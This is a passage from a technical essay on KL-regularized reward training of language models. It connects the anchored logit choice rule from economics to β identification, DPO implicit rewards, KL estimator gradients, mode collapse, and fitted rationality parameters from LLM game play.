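where $P_t(a,b)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ from a menu with only $a$ and $b$. For yogurt over chips, the weight of evidence is 1 at the short deadline and 2 at the long one. For nuts over chips, it is 2 and 4. The order no longer changes with the deadline.

This also gives a different definition of preference. A person prefers $a$ to $b$ if deliberation makes $a$ more likely, even if the person still chooses $a$ less than half the time. For example, at a very short deadline with β = 2, the person would choose nuts over chips only 31 percent of the time, but this indicates a preference for nuts because it is up from 14 percent.

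The *intensity consistency* axiom requires the weights of evidence to have the same order at every deadline. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that choices follow the anchored formula exactly when they satisfy this axiom and the conditions for single deadlines. Two other axioms can replace intensity consistency. Under the first, more time never reverses a preference. Under the second, if one pair of options is at least as hard to tell apart as another at one deadline, it remains so at longer deadlines. A pair is harder to tell apart when its weight of evidence is smaller in absolute value.

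The same result shows how to calculate the parameters. Choose two options $a$ and $b$ for which deliberation favors $a$, and set $u(b) = 0$ and $u(a) = 1$. Then

$$u(x) = \frac{w_t(x,b)}{w_t(a,b)}, \qquad \beta(t) = \frac{1}{w_t(a,b)}, \qquad \log \frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(b)} = \log\frac{P_0(x,b)}{P_0(b,x)}$$

With yogurt as $a$ and chips as $b$, the utility of nuts is 2/1 = 2 at the short deadline, where β is 1, and 4/2 = 2 at the long one, where β is 0.5. The analyst did not need to know any payoffs. But the unit of utility is arbitrary, so only the ratio between the two values of β is meaningful, as with the commuters.

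The method depends on observing choices with no time to deliberate. Without the first column of the table, we could still work out that nuts are twice as far above chips in utility as yogurt is, because the log-odds rise by 2 for nuts and by 1 for yogurt between the two deadlines. But we could not recover the default, because precisions of 0.5 and 1.5 with default log-odds of −0.19 and −0.79 would produce the same choices at both deadlines as the true values. In general, we could add c times the utility to the log default and subtract c from both precisions without changing the choices, as long as both precisions stay positive.

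The calculation also assumes that time pressure changes neither the default nor the utilities. If people in a hurry switch to a different default, the calculation attributes the change in their choices to β or to utility. The axioms provide a test for this, because such a switch would usually change the order of the weights of evidence.

The assumptions so far don't imply that more time leads to better choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that β falls with time if and only if error rates do, and they cite evidence that overly long deadlines can lead to procrastination and fatigue. If errors do decline, and people remain undecided only between options that deliberation gives them no information about, then with unlimited time they always choose a best option. They break ties in proportion to the default, as in the low-β limit of KL-regularized training.

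### Using response times

How long people take to choose is another source of information. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect their formula to the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of binary choice in psychology and neuroscience. In this model, the brain accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold in favor of one. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate.

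For menus with more options, they describe a procedure in which the person repeatedly compares the current favorite with a challenger, keeps the winner, and chooses the favorite when time runs out. Without a default, the procedure approximates the plain logit rule with a precision equal to the threshold. They simulated choices among eight snacks using values based on laboratory estimates. The threshold was 0.849 with four seconds to choose and 1.442 with twelve. The simulated person averaged only 18 comparisons in four seconds and 32 in twelve, yet the choice frequencies were almost indistinguishable from those of the logit rule. An experimenter could therefore estimate the threshold from binary choices and compare it with the λ estimated from larger menus.

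In the drift-diffusion model, a default moves the starting point closer to one threshold, so we can use response times to distinguish a default from a payoff advantage. If the starting point is midway between the thresholds, choices of the better and worse options take equally long on average, and a larger payoff advantage makes both faster by the same amount. If the starting point is closer to the threshold for option A, choices of A are faster on average than choices of B. This holds for the simplest version of the model, in which the payoff advantage and the starting point do not vary between repetitions of the same choice.

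Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, use response times to address a more basic problem. Choice frequencies do not show which option a person prefers unless we assume something about the noise. Suppose someone chooses A 60 percent of the time, and A seems better by 1 unit on those occasions while B seems better by 3 units on the others. B is then better by 0.6 units on average, even though the person chooses A more often.

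If people decide faster when the difference seems larger, their choices of B will be quick and their choices of A slow. The response times are therefore a reason not to treat the more frequent choice as the preferred one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that choices identify preferences, whatever the distribution of the noise, if the distributions of response times satisfy a weaker version of first-order stochastic dominance. Standard random utility and drift-diffusion models always generate data that satisfy this condition. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also identify preferences between pairs of options that the person has not yet faced. With a further restriction on the noise, we can also use response times to predict choice probabilities.

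These results do not separate defaults from preferences. In a random utility model, a default adds a constant to an option's score, so a method that finds which option has the higher average score counts the default as part of the preference. Separating the two still requires either a model of how habit affects response times or one of the other sources of variation.

### What trainers and outsiders can infer about a language model

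A developer who trains a language model with a KL penalty knows β, the reference policy and the reward model, and so doesn't need to estimate them. An outsider may know much less. The table shows what an outsider could infer from exact response probabilities if the trained policy were optimal.

| What the outsider knows | What the probabilities determine |
|---|---|
| Trained policy, reference policy and rewards | β |
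| Trained policy and reference policy | Differences in reward between responses to a prompt, divided by β |
| Two policies trained with the same reward and reference but different unknown β | Differences in reward within prompts, up to one common factor |
| Trained policy and rewards | Neither β nor the reference policy |
| Trained policy only | Only the sum of log reference probability and reward over β |

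Payoff variation was enough to identify β in the two-stakes example because the same option appeared with different payoffs. In the fourth row, rewards vary only from one response to another. This is not enough to identify β, because each response to a given prompt has one reward and its own reference probability.

In the repair example at β = 1, the responses "No", "Yes, partly" and "Yes, fully" have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Fitting a line to their log probabilities gives a slope of only 0.10, which suggests a β of nearly 10. The reference policy makes the high-reward response unlikely, which hides most of the effect of reward. Fitting the log ratios to the reference policy (−0.77, 0.23 and 1.23) instead gives the correct slope of 1. Retraining the model with all rewards doubled would also let an outsider recover β without knowing the reference policy, but few outsiders can retrain the model.

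The fixed-bonus problem returns for an outsider who sees only the trained policy. The KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π<sub>ref</sub>, so the outsider cannot tell whether a response is common because the reference policy favored it or because the developer rewarded it. If the outsider compares the trained policy with the wrong base model, the inferred reward of each response is off by β times the log ratio of the two base models' probabilities for that response.

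The second row of the table is the basis of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the log ratio to define an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt. Training adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards fit the recorded comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

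The implicit reward can differ from the reward behind the comparisons by a constant that depends on the prompt. Such a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and Yamashita and colleagues point out that it also cancels out of the predicted probability of any ranking. In the repair example, the implicit rewards are the true rewards minus 0.77. If all three true rewards were 10 points higher, the implicit rewards would be the same. We can therefore use them to say that "Yes, fully" is 2 points better than "No", but not to decide whether the model answered this prompt better than another.

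The comparisons may leave even more undetermined. Yamashita and colleagues describe three programs, of which only the first and third can be ranked. The second program's score cancels out of the likelihood, so the data can't determine it. Similarly, if the responses to a prompt fall into two groups that labelers never compare with each other, directly or through a chain of other comparisons, any difference in reward between the groups fits the data equally well. A trained network will still assign implicit rewards to all the responses, but the differences between the groups come from the starting model and how the network generalizes.

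Comparisons fix the unit of reward, because the Bradley-Terry model equates a difference in reward with the log-odds of a preference. An outsider can therefore estimate an unknown β. Suppose labelers prefer one response to another 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.5, and the log ratios of the two responses differ by 5. If training reached its optimum, β is about 0.5/5 = 0.1. But the unit depends on how consistent the labelers are. If they became twice as consistent without changing their values, every difference in reward would double, and a developer who wanted the same policy would have to double β.

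## Whether trained language models follow the rule

An outsider can recover β or the reward from response probabilities only if training reached its optimum. Taking logs of the optimal policy gives a way to check this, one prompt at a time:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

If we plot each response's log ratio against its reward, the points for each prompt should lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. The intercept can differ between prompts.

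### Testing the line

The test requires several responses to one prompt, their rewards, and their log probabilities under both models. Zhang measures how far a policy is from the line by taking the variance of (reward − β × log ratio) and dividing it by 2β. This measure is zero only at the optimum and can be computed without Z. In the repair example at β = 1, it is 0.225 for the untrained reference policy. The value of the training objective is a less sensitive check because it changes little near the optimum.

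An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-3B picked 1 or 2, can serve as a simple test of the rule. Both answers had the same reward, so their log ratios should be equal. But nearly every ordinary run ended up with only one answer, and it was not always 1, the answer the original model was more likely to give. Under the formula, the less likely answer cannot become the more likely one when the rewards are equal. The formula matched the results better in the same researchers' small simulation, where the optimum is easier to reach.

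This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, but there are general reasons to expect trained models to depart from the rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that many practical algorithms optimize substitutes for the KL-regularized objective, and it claims its equivalence results only for the target of training.

### Stopping early

A run that ends early can have the wrong slope even if the points lie on a perfect line. Consider an idealized form of training in which each response's log probability rises at a rate equal to its penalized reward minus the average penalized reward. Starting from the reference policy, the difference between two log ratios after training time $t$ is

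$$\frac{1 - e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}\,\bigl(r(a) - r(b)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the slope of the line. Early on it is close to $t$ for every β, but it eventually approaches 1/β. The table shows the slope at $t = 5$.

| β used in training | Slope at the optimum | Slope at $t = 5$ | β we would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

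In the last two runs, the length of training determines the slope, and a tenfold change in β makes almost no difference.

Ordinary gradient training can also bend the line. If the policy stores a separate score for each response, each score's gradient is multiplied by that response's current probability. In the repair example, the first update changes the scores of "No", "Yes, partly" and "Yes, fully" in the proportions −0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. Both "Yes" responses gain the same amount relative to "No", although the formula requires "Yes, fully" to gain twice as much. "Yes, fully" has the larger reward advantage but is a third as likely as "Yes, partly", so training reinforces it less often. The same mechanism may have contributed to the collapse in the 1-or-2 task, since the more common of two equally good answers gains faster. In a real network, responses also share parameters, so an update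 based on one response changes the probabilities of others.

### Errors in the gradient of the penalty

Training code uses sampled tokens to estimate the KL divergence. Let ρ be a sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common estimators, K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both equal the KL divergence on average, and researchers often prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample.

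However, training uses the gradient of the divergence, and a correct estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimator's value for each token and how often each token is sampled. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in sampling, while adding it to the loss accounts only for the change in value. The table shows Shah and colleagues' results for training samples drawn from the current policy.

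| Estimator | Where it is used | Average gradient | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Incorrect | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Incorrect | Stable |

The first row matches the method that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. In the second row, the penalty's gradient averages zero because probabilities sum to 1, so there is effectively no penalty. Shah and colleagues tried this version on mathematics problems at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every value except 0.1. If the penalty were working, we would expect instability to decline steadily as β rose, but it did not. The correct version also scored better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

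The last row matters most in practice, because GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses K3 in the loss. For a response of one token, the average gradient is exactly that of the reversed penalty, KL(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy under that penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the repair example at β = 1, Λ is about 2.21, and the log ratios are −0.79, −0.19 and 1.57. They rise by 0.60 and then by 1.76, whereas the usual penalty gives two equal steps of 1. A model trained this way could reach its optimum and still fail the linearity test. For longer responses, the code applies the reversed penalty to each token but ignores how earlier tokens affect later penalties, so neither formula is exact.

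### Clipped updates and moving references

The correct gradient in the first row also requires samples from the current policy. When large models train, separate machines often generate responses with a policy several updates old. Zhang notes that even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities. Algorithms such as PPO correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They clip these ratios, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, to keep extreme values from dominating, but Zhang points out that clipping biases the update.

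Clipping also differs from a penalty for leaving the reference policy, because it restricts each round of updates separately, and the next round starts from the new policy. If a token's probability rose by 20 percent in each of 50 rounds, it would end up about 9,000 times as high.

Developers can also reset the reference policy to the current policy during training. Suppose each stage reaches its optimum before the next reset, with the same reward and β. After $k$ stages,

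$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp(k\,r(y)/\beta)$$

so relative to the original model, the temperature is β/$k$. Two stages at β = 1 in the repair example give probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as one stage at β = 0.5. The line is still straight, but its slope depends on which model we compare the policy with. Zhang's own method resets the reference continually, by anchoring each update to the policy that generated the data. Its β therefore limits the size of each step, and repeated steps can move the policy arbitrarily far from where it started.

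### When DPO and reward-based training agree

DPO has the same target as training with a reward model, but only under certain conditions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy makes the preferred response in every pair the more likely one. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the other, this requires

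$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

The condition can easily fail. In the repair example, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer "Yes, fully" to "No" 88 percent of the time, but "No" is six times as likely as "Yes, fully" under the reference policy. At β = 2, the optimal policy still gives "No" a probability of 0.44 and "Yes, fully" a probability of 0.20.

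But DPO has the same optimum in this case. With unlimited comparisons, its loss is lowest when β times the change in log-odds equals the difference in reward. Here the log-odds of "Yes, fully" over "No" rise from −1.79 to −0.79, and β times this rise of 1 is 2, the difference in reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reward-based training also favors the dispreferred response in such cases. Their condition therefore identifies when the shared optimum favors the response raters disprefer, not when the two methods have different optima. It does describe a practical problem with DPO, because the loss can fall while the policy still favors the worse response, and the gradient weakens as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues propose a version with an added constraint that makes the preferred response more likely.

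The methods do diverge when data are limited. If a pair was compared only once, the best fit to that comparison makes the difference in implicit reward infinite, even if the raters would have split 60 to 40 over many comparisons. A separate reward model can overfit in the same way, but the network and its training usually restrain it differently. Yang and colleagues list several earlier results on these differences:

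- Fisch and coauthors found that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability.
- Lin and coauthors found that the implicit rewards generalize worse than an explicit reward model to unfamiliar data.
- Im and Li studied the gaps that arise when the policy and the reward model differ in what they can represent.

The first result is possible because DPO compares only the responses in its dataset. Both responses in a pair can become less likely as long as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's increases. The lost probability goes to text that nobody rated.

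### An exponent on the reference policy

Even a perfectly trained policy can depart from the rule if we measure reward by the quality of a response and raters also respond to something else. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favor typical text, meaning text that a base model considers likely. If $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the quality of a response, the reward learned from such raters is

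$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Substituting this into the anchored logit rule gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference policy now has an exponent γ = 1 + α/β. When α is positive, γ is above 1, and typical responses gain probability relative to equally good alternatives. (Adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty instead lowers the exponent below 1.) The log ratio is still linear in the reward the model was trained on, but not in true quality. We can test for the exponent by regressing the log probability under the trained policy on the log reference probability and quality. The coefficient on the log reference probability is γ, and the coefficient on quality is 1/β.

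Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether people rated the more typical response as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates are clearly positive, but typical responses may also be clearer or better organized, and matching on correctness does not rule this out.

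The size of the effect on training is much less certain. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, enough to turn reference odds of two to one into about 100 to one. But the estimate of α uses the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the corresponding α is 0.0057, so the exponent is 1.057 and odds of two to one become 2.08 to one.

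A more accurate reward model would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve it, and that the bias persists as preference data grows.

### Sampling temperature

The temperature τ that a user sets when generating text also puts an exponent on the reference policy. Sampling whole responses at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales:

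$$\pi_\tau(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/\tau}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta\tau}\right)$$

Lowering β increases only the reward's influence, while lowering τ increases the influence of both the reward and the reference policy. Actual systems apply τ to each token instead of to whole responses, which gives a third result. The table shows all three results for the repair example.

| Settings | "No" | "Yes, partly" | "Yes, fully" |
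|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, τ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.5, τ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| β = 1, τ = 0.5, whole responses | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| β = 1, τ = 0.5, token by token | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

As β approaches zero, the policy always answers "Yes, fully", which has the highest reward. As the sampling temperature τ approaches zero, it always answers "Yes, partly", which was already the most likely response. Changing τ therefore can't undo or reproduce the effect of a choice of β, unless the reference policy is uniform.

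### Collapse onto few answers

Models often produce less varied text after reward training. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this can happen even with perfect optimization. A low β magnifies small differences in reward, and answers with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so the optimal policy tends to concentrate on a few responses. More computation or better exploration would only bring the model closer to that policy.

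*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to a different part of the objective, the maximization of expected reward. According to the paper, the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The idealized training described earlier helps to reconcile the two arguments. There, the log-odds between a better and a worse response grow without limit unless a penalty is applied, in which case they stop growing once they have changed by the difference in reward divided by β. The penalty therefore restrains collapse, but a β as low as 0.001 allows too large a change to preserve much variety.

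The loss of variety is sometimes modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a reward model and two ordinary algorithms. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of kinds of response barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, within the margin of error. Variety in wording rose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise reports that collapse is not guaranteed and that, depending on the model and dataset, output is sometimes more varied than the text it is meant to match.

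A model that gives one answer to a prompt may give others if the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues found that asking models for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response, increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be necessary, since asking for all possible answers worked about as well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). With up to 1,000 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 94 percent of the possible answers with this simpler request and 92 percent when it also had to state probabilities. These results are compatible with the anchored rule because each prompt has its own reference distribution, and the one for a list differs from the one for a single response.

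### Estimates of λ for language models

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) fitted truncated quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to 22 language models playing 13 one-shot games, according to Pechon-Elkins and Chun's *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Pechon-Elkins and Chun also estimated λ in a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, announces a number at least that high, and decides which of the other player's announcements to challenge. A higher announcement earns points, but a player caught bluffing loses points.

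| Model | λ | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 |

The intervals are narrow, but they do not account for the possibility that the QRE model is wrong. The fit used a payoff formula that differs from the game's actual payoffs. A fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as every version of QRE that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same five language models had an estimated λ of zero, which under the logit rule implies random choice, yet they cooperated about 90 percent of the time. The payoff formula apparently favored defection, so the logit rule could not explain frequent cooperation at any positive λ.

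The first version of the paper reported λ estimates for Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini that did not describe either model's behavior. Both models often used up their token limit before answering in the bluffing game, and the software silently replaced the missing answers with a fixed move. This happened in 1,274 of 1,280 cases for Kimi K2. The corrected version withdraws both estimates.

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the payoffs. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the story about claims and challenges with a formal or minimal description, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8 percent to about 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. They do not report λ for the new descriptions, but λ is estimated from choice frequencies, so a shift as large as GPT-4o-mini's would change the estimate. Only the original wording used the word "bluff", so the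 effect may not come from removing the story.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six versions of GPT-5 in games from earlier experiments with people. They compared logit QRE, which assumes that players choose independently, with a model that allows players' choices to be correlated. The correlated model fitted games between AI players better overall. Logit QRE fitted the human–AI games better, but the researchers had constructed those games by combining human and AI choices as if they were independent. The correlated model is very flexible because it has a separate tolerance for each action of each player, so its better fit in the AI games is only limited evidence against the logit rule.

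### Randomness within and between prompts

Fitting λ means treating variation in choices as noise around a payoff comparison. Foster (2026) shows in *Do Language Models Mix?* that the variation can have another source. Foster had six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play an asymmetric matching pennies game like Ochs's, and varied the names of the actions and their order in the prompt.

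When the models reasoned before answering, they responded strongly to their own payoffs, as people do. When the row player's top prize was largest, they chose the action that could win it 95 to 99.7 percent of the time. Human subjects in an earlier experiment chose it 96 percent of the time, while Nash equilibrium predicts 50 percent.

In the symmetric version of the game, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432. The row player chose each action about 50 percent of the time only because Foster had listed each one first half the time. Logit QRE also predicts 50 percent in this version, whatever the value of λ. An analyst who pooled the replies would find a close fit at every λ and miss that the models were almost perfectly predictable. A default that depends on the order of the options, like the preference for round numbers in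 dictator games, describes this behavior better than noise does.

Foster did not estimate λ, but his results are hard to reconcile with a constant one. Suppose a model with fixed beliefs about its opponent chooses an action 60 percent of the time. If λ were constant, making all payoffs ten times as large would raise this to 98 percent. In the experiment, a tenfold increase in hypothetical payoffs moved no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points. Quadrupling the payoffs had a similarly small effect on people.

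The models also had trouble randomizing on request. When they were told to choose one option with a stated probability, the reasoning models almost always picked the more likely option. Access to a random number generator reduced their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

### Why a fitted λ does not measure β

Suppose an optimally trained model chooses between two actions in a game. Its reference policy may already respond to payoffs, because people in its training text do. Call that precision $\lambda_0$. Suppose also that reward training gave $k$ units of reward for each unit of game payoff. If the actions' names and order have no effect, the precision we observe at sampling temperature τ is

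$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_0 + k/\beta}{\tau}$$

An estimate of λ is one number, but the right side has four unknowns, so the estimate alone can't determine them. Pechon-Elkins and Chun make part of this point when they warn that their estimates depend on the units of payoff and can't be separated from the sampling temperature.

If reward training never involved game payoffs, $k$ is zero and β has no effect on λ. A model with $\lambda_0$ = 0.5 would then have a λ of 0.5 at τ = 1, whether β was 1 or 0.001. With $k$ = 0.01, the same model would have a λ of 0.51 at β = 1 and 10.5 at β = 0.001. Without knowing what the developer rewarded, we can't tell whether a high λ came from a light penalty or from the text the model learned from.

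## What the regularization coefficient means and how to set it

Papers often report β as a bare number, such as 0.05, which means little without the scale of the reward. The optimal policy, like the commuters' choices, depends on the rewards only through their differences divided by β. Suppose one reward model's scores for typical responses to a prompt differ by about 1 point, and another's differ by about 5. A β of 0.05 with the second model is as weak a penalty as 0.01 with the first. Copying a coefficient from one project to another therefore changes the effective strength of the penalty unless the rewards share a scale. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation also changes it, but subtracting their average does not.

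### β in units of rater preference

Differences in Bradley-Terry rewards are log-odds of preference. Substituting them into the anchored logit rule gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the raters' odds to the tenth power. The table gives the multiplier.

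| Raters who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.4 | 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 75% | 3 | 59,049 | 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| 90% | 9 | 3.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>95</sup> |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At these values, the optimal policy almost always chooses the response that a modest majority of raters prefer, although a short training run may stop well before reaching that point.

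The formula also gives the majority of raters needed to reverse the reference policy's ranking of two responses. Suppose the reference policy makes $b$ a thousand times as likely as $a$. For $a$ to become more likely than $b$, more than 99.9 percent of raters must prefer it at β = 1, but only 67 percent at β = 0.1 and 52 percent at β = 0.01.

These conversions assume that rewards are log-odds of preference, which can fail in two ways. First, according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers replace raters' split judgments with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. A pair that divides raters 55 to 45 then has the same label as one that divides them 95 to 5, so the reward no longer reflects the size of the majority. Second, the Bradley-Terry model may fit the preferences badly. With unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, it ranks responses by how often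 they beat a randomly drawn alternative, a method known in voting theory as the Borda rule. It can therefore give a response a higher reward than another that beats it in a direct comparison, as in the earlier example of cyclic preferences.

### Noise or distrust

A lower β is always an improvement only if the reward is exactly what the developer wants. Economists would call a chooser with a high β imprecise, and reading β as a model's degree of irrationality gives the right choice probabilities. But that reading also suggests that a lower β is better even when the reward is flawed.

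A different reading treats the penalty as insurance against a wrong reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a version of this argument for an entropy bonus, and it extends to the KL penalty. Suppose the reward model overstates the value of each response $y$ by an unknown amount $\Delta(y)$, which may be negative. For any policy,

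$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \Delta] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\Delta/\beta}\right] \le 1$$

The regularized objective is the policy's average reward under the worst reward errors that the constraint allows. Each error is β times the response's log ratio, so the errors are largest for the responses that training has promoted most. Subtracting these errors from the rewards gives the penalized rewards, and under the optimal policy every response has the same penalized reward.

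Under this constraint, the penalty guards against rewards that are too high by at most β log(1/$p$) for a response with reference probability $p$. At β = 0.1, this is 0.07 for a response that the reference policy gives half the time and 1.38 for one that it gives once in a million. Using the KL penalty thus amounts to assuming that the reward is reliable for common text and less reliable for rare text. This assumption matches one of the original practical reasons for the penalty, but it would poorly describe a reward model that makes large mistakes about ordinary responses.

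Inconsistent raters produce smaller reward differences, so their noise already affects the policy through the reward. Raising β because raters are inconsistent counts the same noise twice, unless the aim is to guard against errors in the fitted reward. Human experiments can't supply a value for β, because λ varies so much between games.

### Matching the raters' preferences

One proposal does fix the coefficient. Xiao and colleagues consider two responses that divide raters 51 to 49. Maximizing reward alone would always produce the slightly more popular one. They ask for a policy that reproduces the raters' shares instead, which they call preference matching:

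$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

To find a penalty or bonus with this solution, they add an unknown function $R(\pi(y))$ to the reward of each response. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability must be the same for every response, so

$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = \text{constant}$$

The target policy has $r(y) = \log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

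$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants don't affect the solution because $C_1$ adds the same amount to every reward and $C_2/\pi$ adds a fixed total once we average over responses. That leaves an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1, so there is nothing to tune.

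The optimal policy under the usual KL penalty matches the raters' preferences in general only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer $a$ to $b$, but the reference policy chooses $a$ 20 percent of the time and $b$ 80 percent. The optimal policy then chooses $a$ 37 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. A β of 0.38 would match the raters for this pair, but other pairs would need other values. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family does not remove the mismatch.

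With only an entropy bonus, nothing keeps the model from producing gibberish. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens in its own text. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity was about 2,344 with the entropy bonus and 7 with the KL penalty. For the larger Llama-2-7B, it was 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 with the penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only where the reference probability was above a threshold and kept the KL penalty elsewhere.

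To measure success, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair with those implied by the reward model. The table gives the KL divergence between these two distributions, so zero is a perfect match. The third and fifth columns use the best of three thresholds.

| β | Llama-2-7B, KL penalty | Llama-2-7B, conditional method | OPT-1.3B, KL penalty | OPT-1.3B, conditional method |
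|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
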